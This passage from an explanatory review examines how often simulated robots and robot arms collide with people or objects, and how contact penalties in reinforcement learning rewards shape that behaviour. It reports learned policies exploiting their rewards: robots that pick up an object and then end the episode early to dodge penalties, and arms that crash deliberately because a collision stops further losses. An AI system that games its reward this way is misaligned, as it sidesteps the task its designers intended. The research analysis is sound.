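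Their own discomfort term draws on proxemics, the study of how much space people keep between one another. It assigns a cost to the area around each person, highest close to the body and fading with distance. At each step, the robot loses points if it moves into costlier space and gains points if it moves out again. The researchers compared this term with two earlier ones, based on the distance to people and on how fast the robot closes in on them. They tested all of them with two existing policy designs, AttnGraph and MultiSoc. The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision with a person:

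| Discomfort term | Circle, AttnGraph | Circle, MultiSoc | Corridor, AttnGraph | Corridor, MultiSoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 11 | 27 | 38 |
| Distance | 16 | 16 | 31 | 33 |
| Closing speed | 13 | 13 | 37 | 19 |
| Personal space | 12 | 10 | 23 | 20 |

In the circle, where people crossed from one side to the other, results with and without the personal-space term differed no more than results from different training runs. In the corridor, the new term reduced collisions by 4 points for one design and 18 for the other, while the two older terms sometimes increased them. A penalty for discomfort is therefore not a dependable way to prevent collisions, even though it is meant to keep the robot away from people.

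The new term had a clearer effect on how closely the robots passed people. In the corridor, the average closest approach for AttnGraph grew from 0.16 to 0.67 metres, while the robot's path became about 6% longer. Soualhi and colleagues calculated these distances from successful episodes only, so they exclude runs in which the robot hit someone. Making the term much stronger lowered the success rate, because the robots began to avoid narrow gaps they could have used.

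Without a discomfort term, these robots still hit someone in 11% to 38% of episodes, although each collision lost them 10 points and the 10 they would have earned by arriving. Risking a collision can sometimes earn more reward on average. Suppose a robot can either wait for a gap and arrive ten steps later, or cut in front of someone. Soualhi and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so waiting reduces the 10 points for arrival to 9.04. Cutting in earns 10 − 20*p* on average, where *p* is the chance of a collision, which is more than waiting earns if *p* is below 4.8%. This calculation leaves out the reward for progress and assumes that any collision happens at the moment of arrival. A robot may face several such choices in one crossing.

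Gambles of this size are unlikely to explain a 38% collision rate. The robots received the positions of people within 5 metres but not their speeds. Soualhi and colleagues found that narrowing the robot's field of view or shortening its range lowered success further. As in the experiment by Gong and colleagues, limited foresight probably explains many of the collisions.

Collision rates can be much lower in other simulators. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) trained a policy on scenes reconstructed from online videos. The policy gained 5 points for arriving and lost 5 for hitting a pedestrian or leaving the walkable ground. It hit pedestrians in 3.7% of episodes and fixed obstacles in 1.9%. We can't infer the effect of the penalty's size from the gap between these rates and those of Soualhi and colleagues, because the crowds and the robot's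 task differ too much.

How well a policy navigates around people depends on training among them as well as on the reward. In the work by Yokoyama and colleagues, a collision with a pedestrian simply ended the episode. Policies trained without pedestrians did so poorly around them that the researchers left those policies out of the comparison. Policies trained in 72 buildings with 12 pedestrians reached their targets in 86% of episodes with three pedestrians. The researchers counted a collision whenever the robot came within 0.3 metres of a person, so their results do not show how hard a robot would have hit anyone, which is what force limits for contact with people restrict.

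All of these experiments used simulated people. When a delivery or security robot hits someone in a street or a shopping centre, the cause could be a faulty sensor, a hand-written rule, a remote operator's mistake or a reward that penalized contact too little. Without a record of how the developer trained the controller, the cause is unknown, and the incident is not evidence about training rewards.

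## How often do robot arms hit or move things they should leave alone?

The training objective of a vision-language-action (VLA) model usually has no term for contact, whether the model only copies demonstrations or is also trained by reinforcement learning on task success. Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *VLA-Stem* that even recent models tuned by reinforcement learning mainly optimise task completion.

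The demonstrations do little to make up for this, because they typically show an arm moving with nothing between it and its target (O'Mahoney, Zoellner and Havoutis, 2026, *DetAug*). A VLA model's training data may never have included an arm steering round a bottle, whereas wheeled robots can practise among loose furniture.

### Tabletop and kitchen tasks

SafeVLA-Bench, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, adds safety measurements to two existing sets of simulated tasks without changing the tasks. (SafeVLA is a separate project, a training method.) In the first set, LIBERO, an arm at a table picks up bowls and groceries, opens a drawer or turns on a stove. The second, RoboCasa-365, is set in kitchens. The researchers tested 24 models, 18 on LIBERO and nine on RoboCasa-365, including three on both. This gave 27 combinations of model and task set, and 22,500 runs in total.

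The study set eight safety conditions and counted a run as unsafe if it broke any that applied to the task. Fixed rules exempt a task from any condition the robot must break to complete it. For example, a robot cannot slide a wine bottle into a rack without tilting it, so the limit on tilting does not apply there. On average, four or five conditions applied to each task.

Fifteen of the tabletop models succeeded in more than 90% of their runs, yet 18% to 28% of their runs were unsafe. The kitchen tasks were harder, with success rates from 32.4% to 81.9%, and 38% to 56% of the successful runs broke a condition. Fan and colleagues compared failed and successful runs in a set of 18,000 and found that 58% of the failures broke a condition, compared with 22% of the successes.

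A higher success rate did not make the kitchen models safer. Among five models that started from the same positions, success ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of safe runs stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%. The most successful model completed the task unsafely in 37.7% of its runs, compared with 20.0% for the least successful.

Two of the fifteen tabletop models had been trained with reinforcement learning, and 76.4% and 78.2% of their runs were safe. The other thirteen had only copied demonstrations, and their share of safe runs ranged from 72.0% to 82.0%. Tuning for success with reinforcement learning therefore had no obvious effect on safety, but two models are too few to be sure, and the study did not compare either model with its version from before that tuning.

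*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on tasks from the same two benchmarks and also found violations in successful runs. It counted violations per opportunity, such as each grasp or release, because a model that gets further into a task has more chances to break a rule. By that measure too, more successful models were not necessarily safer.

### Pushing, pressing and tilting

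Only some of these violations involve hitting or moving the wrong thing. The table gives the percentage of runs that broke each condition, out of the runs to which it applied, with successes and failures counted together:

| Condition | Limit | Tabletop | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander object moves | 5 mm | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| Arm or gripper presses on furniture | 200 N | not measured | 35.6% |
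| Held object presses on furniture | 200 N | not measured | 1.0% |
| Peak force between any two bodies | 200 N | 12.2% | 40.3% |
| Held object tilts while the robot carries it | 15° | 13.4% | 46.9% |
| Held object slips | 2 cm | 0% | not measured |
| Torque in a joint | 87 N·m | 0% | 0% |
| Arm touches itself | any contact | 1.9% | 3.6% |

The first row shows the clearest case of pushing. The models pushed a bystander object in about 8% of tabletop runs and just under 2% of kitchen runs, counting runs to which the condition did not apply. The kitchen figure is low partly because the condition applied to only a third of the runs there. For instance, the benchmark does not treat a cabinet door as a bystander when the robot has to move it to open the cabinet.

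Pushing was concentrated in certain tasks. In one group of tabletop tasks, the arm has to pick up a black bowl from among other objects and put it on a plate. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model succeeded in 99% of these runs and pushed an object that wasn't part of the task in 23.5% of them. For all 18 models, pushing accounted for at least three quarters of the violations in successful runs of these tasks.

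It is harder to tell how many of the force violations are collisions. The limit on peak force covers nearly every pair of touching bodies, including the gripper and the object it is supposed to hold, so even a hard tug on a drawer handle can count as a violation. The limit for contact between the arm and furniture is more useful here because it applies only where the task does not call for that contact. Models broke it in about 22% of all kitchen runs. Most of these violations are probably collisions, though a gripper might also press hard on a counter while picking something up.

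Tilting a held object was the most common kitchen fault as a share of the runs in which the benchmark checked for it. A robot can spill a drink this way without hitting anything. Slipping and excess torque contributed nothing to the simulated results.

### How much depends on the limits

A limit of 5 millimetres is strict, and the 200-newton limit borrows from a standard for robots that work beside people, although the simulated scenes contain none. Fan and colleagues therefore scored the same runs again with other limits. The next table shows the percentage of successful runs that broke at least one condition, averaged over the models:

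| Limits | Tabletop | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 19.6% | 45.9% |
| Force limit lowered to 100 N | 37.2% | 71.1% |
| Force limit raised to 500 N | 10.5% | 25.5% |
| Displacement limit raised to 50 mm | 13.1% | 45.7% |
| Tilt limit raised to 30° | 18.6% | 41.2% |
| Force, displacement, tilt and torque limits all raised | 2.4% | 19.0% |

With all four limits raised, nearly a fifth of the successful kitchen runs were still unsafe, compared with only about one in forty on the tabletop. Most tabletop violations therefore fall between the strict and loose limits, such as a push of less than 5 centimetres or a force between 200 and 500 newtons. Whether such a push matters depends on the object, but the benchmark uses the same limit for every object.

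The force violations were also brief. They typically lasted one control step (0.05 seconds) on the tabletop and about four steps in the kitchens. When Fan and colleagues counted a force only if it stayed above the limit for at least two steps, force violations fell by 64% on the tabletop and 30% in the kitchens. Under that rule, the fifteen best tabletop models were unsafe in 10% to 22% of runs, and 26% to 46% of successful kitchen runs broke a condition.

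Some of the very short peaks may be real knocks. Others may come from the simulator, which computes contact once per step and so only roughly estimates a sudden impact. This affects displacement measurements less because an object usually stays where the robot pushed it.

Changing the limits affected the ranking of the models less than it affected the rates. Fan and colleagues tried six moderate changes. The top model kept its place in 39 of the 57 comparisons where a change altered any model's score.

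### Could the models have avoided it?

Some tasks may be impossible to complete within the limits. In 26 of the 58 tasks, every model that succeeded broke a condition in at least some of its successful runs. In one kitchen task, moving an item from a drawer to the counter, every successful run by every model broke a condition. All the models may have learned the same bad habit, or the limits may be too strict for the task.

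The tuning experiment by Fan and colleagues measured this more clearly for the tasks with the black bowl. π0.5 attempted ten of these tasks, eight times from each of 20 starting positions, for 1,600 runs in all. It succeeded in 1,577 runs but broke a condition in 202 of those, almost always by pushing a bystander object more than 5 millimetres. For 170 of the 202, the model also completed the task safely in another run from the same starting position, but nothing in its training favoured the safe runs.

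The researchers then paired safe and unsafe successes that shared a starting position, which gave 607 pairs. They trained the model on these pairs with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which adjusts the weights to make the model better at reproducing the safe run relative to the unsafe one, using the original model as the baseline.

In 200 test runs from new starting positions, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three repetitions of the training. The success rate fell slightly, from 99.5% to 98.7%. The share of safe runs in the three repetitions was 94.5%, 89.5% and 88.5%, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The weakest repetition gained only seven safe runs out of 200.

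Training on safe examples alone helped less. When the model was trained to copy a random selection of its own safe, successful runs, 86.0% of its runs were safe, only two more out of 200 than before. The figure rose to 88.0%, close to the weakest DPO result, when the model copied safe runs from the two worst tasks more often. The model seems to have learned something from comparisons between good and bad runs that it did not learn from good examples alone, but the researchers ran each copying method only once.

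Before tuning, 24 of the 29 unsafe successes in the test came from just two tasks, in which the bowl stood on a small dish or next to a box of cookies. The researchers tuned and tested the models on the same ten tasks, so the experiment does not show whether the tuned models would push less in a new task. It also does not show whether the method would reduce hard contact with furniture, since nearly all the violations were pushes.

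### When something stands in the way

The original tabletop tasks seldom have an obstacle near the arm's path. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SafeLIBERO, a harder benchmark that adds everyday objects as obstacles to 16 of these tasks. Each task has one version with the obstacle close to the object the robot has to pick up and another with it in the path of the movement. Each version is run 50 times, for 1,600 runs in all.

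The unmodified π0.5 got through only 17.1% of these runs without a collision, although it completed the task in 57.8%. Even if every collision-free run was a success, at least 70% of the successful runs must have included a collision. OpenVLA-OFT, another VLA model, avoided collisions in 11.3% of runs, going by its results on the four groups of tasks. (Hu and colleagues print an average of 5.7%, which does not match those results.)

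Two other teams repeated the test with π0.5 and also counted the runs that were both successful and free of collisions. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives separate results for each group of tasks, and the table shows their average. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) used its own rules for what counts as a collision.

| Test of π0.5 | Completed the task | No collision | Both | Successes with a collision |
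|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 57.8% | 17.1% | not reported | at least 70% |
| Park and colleagues | 56.4% | 17.7% | 15.8% | 72% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | 49.1% | 23.1% | 18.3% | 63% |

The three tests agree closely, even though they define a collision differently. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) reports that the original benchmark detects collisions from where objects end up, and Wilkinson and colleagues give its threshold as 1 millimetre of movement. The benchmark would therefore miss an obstacle that the robot touched but did not move. Wilkinson and colleagues instead checked every contact in the simulator.

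Park and colleagues found that π0.5 collided more often when an obstacle was near the target (88% of runs) than when one was in the arm's path (77%). An arm can pass over or beside an object in its path, but it has to lower its gripper right next to an object beside the target.

Some of these collisions were unavoidable. O'Mahoney and colleagues left about 20% of the benchmark out of their own tests because every grasp or placement in the recorded demonstrations would have hit the obstacle. A model that copies those movements closely could not complete these tasks without a collision. But π0.5 collided in about 80% of runs, so these tasks account for only some of its collisions.

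Hu and colleagues also built AEGIS, a safety layer that locates the most likely obstacle and corrects the model's movements during the run to keep the gripper clear of it. With AEGIS, π0.5 went from avoiding collisions in 17.1% of runs to 68.9%, and its success rate rose from 57.8% to 67.5%.

The rise in success suggests that many of the collisions had interfered with the task. Hu and colleagues describe robots that knocked over an obstacle, which then hid the object they were supposed to pick up. A wheeled robot can earn more reward by pushing through a chair, but these collisions often made the arm fail, so it is unlikely that the model learned them because they helped it complete the task.

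A lack of suitable training examples is a more likely cause of the collisions. SafeLIBERO added obstacles to scenes that the models had learned without them. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a benchmark with its own set of hazardous tasks, reports that training on demonstrations without obstacles made models better at the tasks but left their collision rates high. Raising the number of demonstrations from 50 to 500 per task reduced collisions but did not eliminate them.

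A policy that hits obstacles may also fail its task. Zou and colleagues trained π0.5 on 100 demonstrations of each of three simulated tasks and then added fixed obstacles. On the task of picking up a cube, its success rate fell from 71.7% to 3.3%, and it collided in 87.8% of runs. A test that recorded only success would have revealed this problem, but it would have missed most of the same model's collisions in SafeLIBERO, where the model still completed about half its tasks.

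### From simulated contact to real damage

These percentages do not estimate how often a robot would break something or hurt someone. The simulated scenes contain no people, and among the objects the robot should leave alone, the benchmarks do not distinguish a wine glass from a box of cereal. A run in SafeLIBERO counts as a collision whether the robot nudges a carton by 2 millimetres or sweeps it off the table.

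Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the simulator can also record contact where there is none, because it detects contact using simplified shapes that can extend beyond an object's visible surface. They found that 89% of the collisions recorded for the unmodified model could not be dismissed for this reason, and they left the rest out of their results. False contacts therefore explain little of the model's high collision rate.

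There is little evidence from real arms. Fan and colleagues trained a small model, SmolVLA, on 200 demonstrations and ran it 40 times on an SO-101, a low-cost arm. The robot had to pick up one of four packaged goods and put it in a box, with other household objects on the table. One of the researchers watched the videos and recorded whether the robot moved another object or lost its grip on the target in each run.

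The robot succeeded in 26 of the pilot's 40 runs, and four of those successes were unsafe. In all four, the package slipped or fell before the planned release but still ended up in the box. This confirms that unsafe successes happen on a real arm, but the robot moved another object in only one of them. It moved other objects in four more runs, all of which failed. The arm had no suitable force sensors, so the researchers could not check the contact forces that dominate the kitchen results.

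Two demonstrations on larger arms more closely resemble the simulated collisions. Wilkinson and colleagues trained π0.5 on 430 demonstrations of putting a banana in a bowl on an otherwise clear table. When they added clutter, the arm still completed the task but hit several objects on the way. Hu and colleagues report that an arm controlled by a version of π0.5 ran straight into the obstacles they had set out in two tasks. Neither group gives a collision rate for these real-world runs, and both chose scenes to show what their safety systems could do.

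The figures may also leave out damage to the objects robots are supposed to pick up. *ManiPhysicsBench* (2026) tested models for this kind of damage, using objects such as eggs, strawberries and paper cups. On one of its two simulated platforms, models moved the object successfully in 48.3% of runs, but they did so without a damaging grip in only 13.5% of runs. A test that looks only for collisions would not count a crushed egg as a failure, because the task requires the robot to touch the egg.

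## What happens when a contact penalty is added to the reward?

A contact penalty made the wheeled robots in the scanned interiors take longer routes, and a large penalty kept some of them from reaching their destinations. Penalties can do more damage when a robot has to fetch and carry things, because the job requires reaching among other objects. Ni and colleagues ran the clearest controlled test of this in simulated kitchens. Their penalty ruined most training runs when it applied from the start, but made the robot more careful when it was added later.

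### A charge on where things end up

The robot had 200 steps to find an object, pick it up with its arm and carry it to a given spot. It had a depth camera and the coordinates of its next goal. Ni and colleagues trained it in 19 kitchens, then tested it in five others, using kinds of objects it had never carried, such as eggs and spatulas.

The task reward came from *ManipulaTHOR* (2021), which introduced the task. The robot earned 10 points for delivering the object, 5 for picking it up, and smaller amounts for moving its arm toward the object and then the object toward its destination. No term depended on contact, so Ni and colleagues added one:

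new reward at each step = task reward + λ × (*d* before the step − *d* after the step)

Here *d* is the sum of the distances of all other objects from their starting positions, and λ is the penalty weight, which was 15 in the main experiment. With distances in metres, a robot that pushes a chair 40 centimetres out of place loses 6 points. If it pushes the chair back into place, it regains the 6 points.

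Over a whole episode, the intermediate values of *d* cancel out. For three steps, the changes add up to (*d*₀ − *d*₁) + (*d*₁ − *d*₂) + (*d*₂ − *d*₃), which is *d*₀ − *d*₃, and *d*₀ is zero because every object starts in its place. Without discounting, this gives:

return = sum of the task rewards − λ × (*d* at the end of the episode)

The penalty therefore depends only on how far objects end up from where they began. In practice, the training program used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a robot that returned the chair ten steps after pushing it would still lose about 0.6 points.

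### Picking up the object and stopping

Ni and colleagues gave every version of the robot 45 million steps of training and repeated each version five times. The table shows average results in the test kitchens:

| Training | Completed the task | Completed it without disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 82.7% | 35.5% |
| Penalty from the start | 18.0% | 10.5% |
| Task reward first, penalty later | 80.1% | 46.5% |
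| PPO-Lagrangian, initial weight 1 | 30.8% | 15.2% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, initial weight 15 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The robot trained on the task alone usually delivered the object, but it left something else out of place in 57% of its successful episodes. Adding the penalty from the start cut both success rates sharply. This approach can work, but it seldom did in this test. The five runs averaged 18.0% success and the middle three only 4.8%, so the best run must have succeeded in more than 70% of episodes.

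Three further versions combined the penalty with an extra training exercise, such as predicting whether the next action would move something. Across all four versions, 16 of the 20 runs succeeded in fewer than 10% of episodes. In these failed runs, the robot picked up the object 94.1% of the time, then ended the episode itself within about seven steps. This earned it the 5 points for the pick-up and avoided the risk of knocking anything over on the way to the destination.

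This is a *local optimum*, a policy that small changes only make worse, although a very different policy would earn more. Some invented numbers show why a robot early in training gets stuck there. Suppose the robot has just picked up the object, and from then on it earns 10 points for delivering it and loses 15 points for every metre by which it displaces other things. If it delivers the object one time in five, it earns 2 points on average before the penalty, so continuing is better than stopping only if it displaces things by less than about 13 centimetres in total. If it delivers the object four times in five, it earns 8 points on average, and the limit rises to about 53 centimetres. (This leaves out discounting and the reward for progress.) A policy that always stops early also gets no practice at carrying, so it never becomes skilled enough for continuing to earn more than stopping.

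Ni and colleagues therefore trained the robot on the task alone for 20 million steps and added the penalty for the remaining 25 million. At the end of the first stage, the robot completed the task in 73.3% of episodes and did so without disturbance in 31.7%. By the end of the second, these figures had risen to 80.1% and 46.5%. Compared with training on the task alone for all 45 million steps, this schedule lowered the success rate by 2.6 percentage points and raised the rate of success without disturbance by 11 points.

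The penalty helped, but the robots still left something out of place in 42% of successful episodes. For the best models, the total displacement was less than a metre in nearly all successful episodes, which is still enough to push a glass off a table. In about 5% of test episodes, the robots moved objects and then put them back, which the penalty formula allows.

PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning, adjusts the penalty weight during training. It did better than a fixed penalty applied from the start of training when its weight began at 1, but failed completely when its weight began at 15. The test was hard for it because Ni and colleagues set the cost limit at zero. The total cost of an episode could not be negative, so the weight could rise but never fall. PPO-Lagrangian also had no first stage of training on the task alone. A fairer comparison would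 have started it from a policy that could already deliver the object, but Ni and colleagues report no such run.

### Does learning the task first work elsewhere?

In *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026) tested the same order of training on a wider range of simulated robots. Their added terms discouraged jerky movement, effort and the wrong speed, so the results apply to penalties in general rather than to contact penalties specifically. On four tasks for a robot arm, the average success rate was 62.1% with the full reward from the start and 97.6% when the added terms came later. For a wheeled robot, the rate rose from 52.4% to 65.8%.

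The timing of the switch made little difference as long as the robot had had time to learn the task. Phasing the new terms in gradually worked slightly better than adding them all at once. (*Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) uses a gradual schedule for simulated cars, raising the penalties for collisions and for leaving the road while the reward for progress fades to zero.) But when Freitag and colleagues tripled the weight of the added terms, the arms failed almost every time under either order of training. They also cite a study of autonomous trucks by Pathare and colleagues that found a three-stage reward largely ineffective.

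*Trajectory First* (2025) tested penalties on contact itself by training a simulated arm to press a button. When the researchers greatly increased the collision penalties, an existing training method produced policies that never touched the button. Their own method first searched for complete movements that earned a high return, then used those movements as examples while training the policy. Every policy trained this way pressed the button despite the higher penalties. Like leaving the penalty out at first in the kitchens, supplying good examples gave the policy a workable way to do the task before it had to learn caution.

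Other projects have used staged training for robot hands and pairs of arms. *ClutterDexGrasp* (2025) trains a hand to grasp single objects, then objects in clutter, and penalises excessive fingertip force only in a third stage. In *Morphologically Symmetric Reinforcement Learning for Ambidextrous Bimanual Manipulation* (2025), two arms learned six tasks before the researchers added a safety penalty and more variation in the simulator. Performance generally fell after these additions, then recovered. It stayed steady on a box-lifting task, where training had included collision penalties and varied objects from the start. The early penalty evidently did not stop the arms from learning that task.

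In some tasks, an early penalty even helps. *Learning to Play Piano in the Real World* (2025) compared a robot hand trained with a penalty for fingertip collisions to one trained without it. Both learned to play with their fingertips, but the hand with the penalty improved faster at first. The other spent much of its training pushing its fingertips into the piano, which was possible because the simulated surfaces were soft. The penalty discouraged this movement, which would not have worked on a real piano.

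Drones also need caution to do their task, since a crash ends the flight. *Learning Speed Adaptation for Flight in Clutter* (2024) reverses the order used in the kitchens by first discouraging speed where the surroundings look dangerous, then rewarding faster flight in a second stage. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026), the average success rate over three tracks was only 36.7% without the reward for avoiding obstacles.

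An early penalty seems most harmful when a robot has to make contact, or come close to it, before it can discover the task's reward. A designer can also keep the penalty and encourage contact in another way. *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) penalized a simulated robot for hard impacts while training it to touch objects, and the penalty alone hindered learning. The researchers then added a reward for contacts whose penalty the program had predicted badly, which encouraged the robot to explore different ways of touching. It learned as quickly as robots trained without a penalty, and it touched objects gently.

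### When a collision ends the episode

Many training programs stop an episode as soon as the robot hits something, which can encourage collisions. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated arm to reach a goal past two upright pillars. In preliminary runs, where a collision ended the episode, a policy penalized for collisions but not for coming close to the pillars ended up colliding in 100% of training episodes.

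Hao does not explain this collapse, but the reward may have caused it. In the main experiments, the arm lost 0.05 points plus its distance from the goal in metres at every step, and another 0.2 points for each step inside a pillar. If the preliminary runs used the same values, an arm hovering 20 centimetres from its goal would lose 0.25 points per step, or 25 points over a full 100-step episode. Hitting a pillar on the fourth step would lose only 1.2 points in all. Reaching the goal would be better still, since it earned a 5-point bonus. But every straight line from the start to a goal passed through at least one pillar, so an untrained arm that headed straight for its goal would crash before it received the bonus.

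*ReBound* (2026), a training method for fast driving, gives the formula behind this effect. Many programs learn the value of each action from a target of this form:

target = reward now + γ × (1 − *c*) × (best value from the next situation)

The discount factor is γ, and *c* is 1 if the action causes a collision and 0 otherwise. After a collision the second part drops out, so the target is only the reward for that step. This leaves the robot worse off if its expected future reward was positive. If that reward was negative, the robot is better off colliding, unless the collision penalty is larger than the losses it avoids.

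Freitag and colleagues scaled each reward term for their wheeled robot to run from −1 to 1 instead of −1 to 0, so that the robot could earn positive reward by staying in the episode and would have less reason to crash immediately. A collision ended the episode but carried no penalty of its own. In their preliminary tests, penalising collisions mainly hindered exploration and did not produce better final policies, though they give no figures for this.

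Hao instead let the episode continue after a collision. The pillars had no physical body, so the arm could pass through them and still reach its goal, but it lost 0.2 points for each step inside. This removed the incentive to crash early, but it also meant that contact reduced the total reward only slightly.

*SEA-Nav* (2026) makes a collision more likely to end the training episode as its four-legged robot reaches its goal more often. Early in training, the robot can usually keep exploring after a collision. When a collision does end the episode, the robot loses extra points. The program can then restart it from about two seconds before the collision, so that it practises the difficult moment again without walking the whole route.

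In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026), the robot also continues after a collision, up to a set number of collisions, which gives it more experience near obstacles. But the program still calculates the value of each collision as if the episode had ended there. If ordinary steps lost points, the calculation would still favour crashing, because everything after the crash would count as zero.

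### How large the penalty has to be

*OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) tested four collision penalties on a simulated arm with two joints. The arm earned 2 points for each step it spent within 3 centimetres of a target and lost a small amount for its distance from the target. A collision ended the episode. With a penalty of 20 points, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle, because the best strategy was to move quickly to the target and risk a collision, which would start a new episode. With a penalty of 1,000, the arm hit the obstacle less often but stayed near its starting position instead of moving to the targets. Penalties of 100 and 200 gave similar returns, but 200 led to half as many collisions as 100.

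Pham and colleagues then trained a six-jointed industrial arm in simulation and ran the resulting policy on the real robot. The arm reached a target behind a balloon but knocked the balloon down. They call this policy "unconstrained" because nothing corrected its movements, but its training did penalize collisions. The arm earned 10 points per step near the target, lost 10 points per step for each metre of distance from it, and lost 100 points for a collision. The balloon test is therefore an example of a collision penalty that failed to prevent contact.

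The penalty was probably more severe than 100 points, because a collision seems to have ended the episode here too, so an arm that crashed also lost the points it would have earned near the target. Even so, after 7,000 simulated episodes the arm had learned to reach the target but not to avoid obstacles. Pham and colleagues also trained policies with a safety layer, which replaced each proposed movement with the nearest one that satisfied a set of safety rules. In simulation these policies never collided, and one of them reached the target behind the balloon without touching the balloon. The real-world comparison consists of single demonstrations, so it gives no collision rate for either policy.

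Raising a penalty has another limitation, which Hao measured with the two pillars. A collision penalty is the same whether the arm passes a pillar at a distance of 1 millimetre or 10 centimetres, while a shorter path saves points. The most rewarding path therefore runs close to the surface. Hao tested whether larger penalties would make the arm keep its distance, and compared them with a *proximity term*, which subtracted up to 1.5 points per step when the gripper came within 8 centimetres of a pillar:

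proximity penalty = 1.5 × ((8 cm − distance to the pillar) / 8 cm)²

At 4 centimetres the arm loses about 0.4 points per step, and at 1 centimetre about 1.1. All the arms trained with pillars 3 centimetres in radius and without any information about where the pillars stood or how wide they were. Hao then made the pillars wider. The last three columns of the table show how often the arm reached its goal without a collision:

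| Penalties in training | Closest approach in training conditions | 3 cm pillars | 4 cm pillars | 5.5 cm pillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Collision 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| Collision 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Collision 0.2, plus proximity | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

With the original pillars, the difference between the first and last rows was small enough to be chance, so testing only those pillars would have shown no benefit from the proximity term. When the pillars were wider than in training, the arms without that term mostly failed, even with a collision penalty 50 times as large. The largest penalty cut collisions with the original pillars from 6.5% to 1.0% of episodes, but only two of its ten training runs coped reasonably well with the widest pillars.

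The wider margin lengthened the arm's path by about 19%, and the arm sometimes ran out of time before reaching goals at the far edge of the area. Doubling the weight of the proximity term kept the policy from learning to reach the goal in three of ten training runs. A proximity term therefore needs tuning too, and the right weight depends on when the penalty begins. In the kitchens, a weight of 15 worked well when introduced in the second stage of training but badly when used from the start. A designer who had tried it only from the start might have concluded that it was too high.

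### What the policy can sense

Hao's arms avoided pillars they could not detect because the pillars stood in almost the same place in every episode. The policy could memorize a safe route, which is enough in a fixed work area as long as nobody brings in a wider pillar. In a separate test, Hao gave the policy each pillar's position and distance from the gripper. Without the proximity term, the arm still collided in 83.1% of episodes with the widest pillars, which was not reliably better than the 90.4% for the arm without that information. The pillars never changed size in training, so training did little to teach the policy to use the measurements.

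*ManipulaTHOR* reports a similar result for a robot whose reward ignored contact. With a depth camera, the robot completed its task in 68.7% of episodes, and in 39.4% it did so without disturbing anything. Without a camera, the figures were 18.7% and 10.3%. The robot succeeded far more often with the camera, but the share of successes that left the kitchen undisturbed hardly changed, at 57% with the camera and 55% without. The robot without a camera may have succeeded mainly in easier episodes with less to hit, so the comparison probably understates how much the camera helped the robot avoid disturbing objects.

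When the reward included the contact penalty, the robots that had completed both stages of training in the kitchens almost always used their extra camera movements to look down at the start of an episode.

If a robot cannot detect an obstacle whose position changes every episode, the contact penalties would appear random given its inputs. Unless it could find routes that were usually clear, the surest way to incur fewer penalties would be to move less, and making each penalty larger would only strengthen that incentive.

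## What should a contact cost measure?

A designer who penalizes contact has to decide what to measure. Xia and colleagues counted the steps in which a robot touched something, Ni and colleagues measured how far objects ended up from where they started, and Hao's proximity term grew as the gripper approached a pillar. A designer can also measure force. Training lowers whichever measure the designer picks, but each of them can stay low while the robot does something the designer would object to.

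| Measure | Typical formula for one time step | What the simulator must compute | What stays cheap for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch | 1 if the contact force exceeds a tiny threshold, otherwise 0 | Whether two bodies touch | A hard hit, if it is short |
| Force | Sum of the contact forces, in newtons | The strength of every contact | Light pressure, for a while |
| Displacement | Increase in the objects' total distance from their starting positions | The position of every movable object | Pressing on anything that cannot move |
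| Proximity | ((*D* − *d*) / *D*)² if the gap *d* is smaller than a safe distance *D*, otherwise 0 | The shortest gap between the robot and each object | Speed outside the safe distance, and extra force once the gap is zero |

Displacement is the only one of the four measures that captures an object the robot moves indirectly, by knocking something else into it. A force penalty is affected by any errors in the simulator's contact calculation.

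The Safety Gym benchmark uses a yes-or-no cost for contact, which ignores severity. Fan and colleagues point out that, with a limit of 200 newtons, such a cost treats a force of 201 newtons the same as one of 500.

### A gentle push and a hard shove

Suppose a robot has to move a 10-kilogram box 45 centimetres to clear its path, and friction with the floor resists with 30 newtons. The robot can push gently, with about 30 newtons for 3 seconds. Or it can shove the box with 180 newtons for a tenth of a second and let it slide the rest of the way. With 50 time steps per second, the measures come out as follows:

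| Measure | Gentle push | Hard shove |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in contact | 150 | 5 |
| Force, summed over the steps | 4,500 N | 900 N |
| Force above 100 N, summed over the steps | 0 N | 400 N |
| Highest force | 30 N | 180 N |
| Displacement of the box | 45 cm | 45 cm |

A touch penalty is 30 times lower for the shove than for the gentle push, so it favours the shove, just as a small one favoured ramming the chair over dragging it. A penalty on the summed force is also lower for the shove, by a factor of five, because the robot's push has to make up for friction the whole time the box is moving. The box moves for only 0.6 seconds after the shove, compared with 3 seconds during the gentle push. A displacement penalty would be the same for both, and a proximity penalty would be higher for the gentle push, which keeps the gap at zero for longer.

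To give the gentle push a smaller penalty, the designer has to penalise either the highest force or only the force above some limit. But with a limit of 100 newtons, the gentle push gets no penalty, so the robot may push boxes aside whenever that saves time.

### Reaching with one foot

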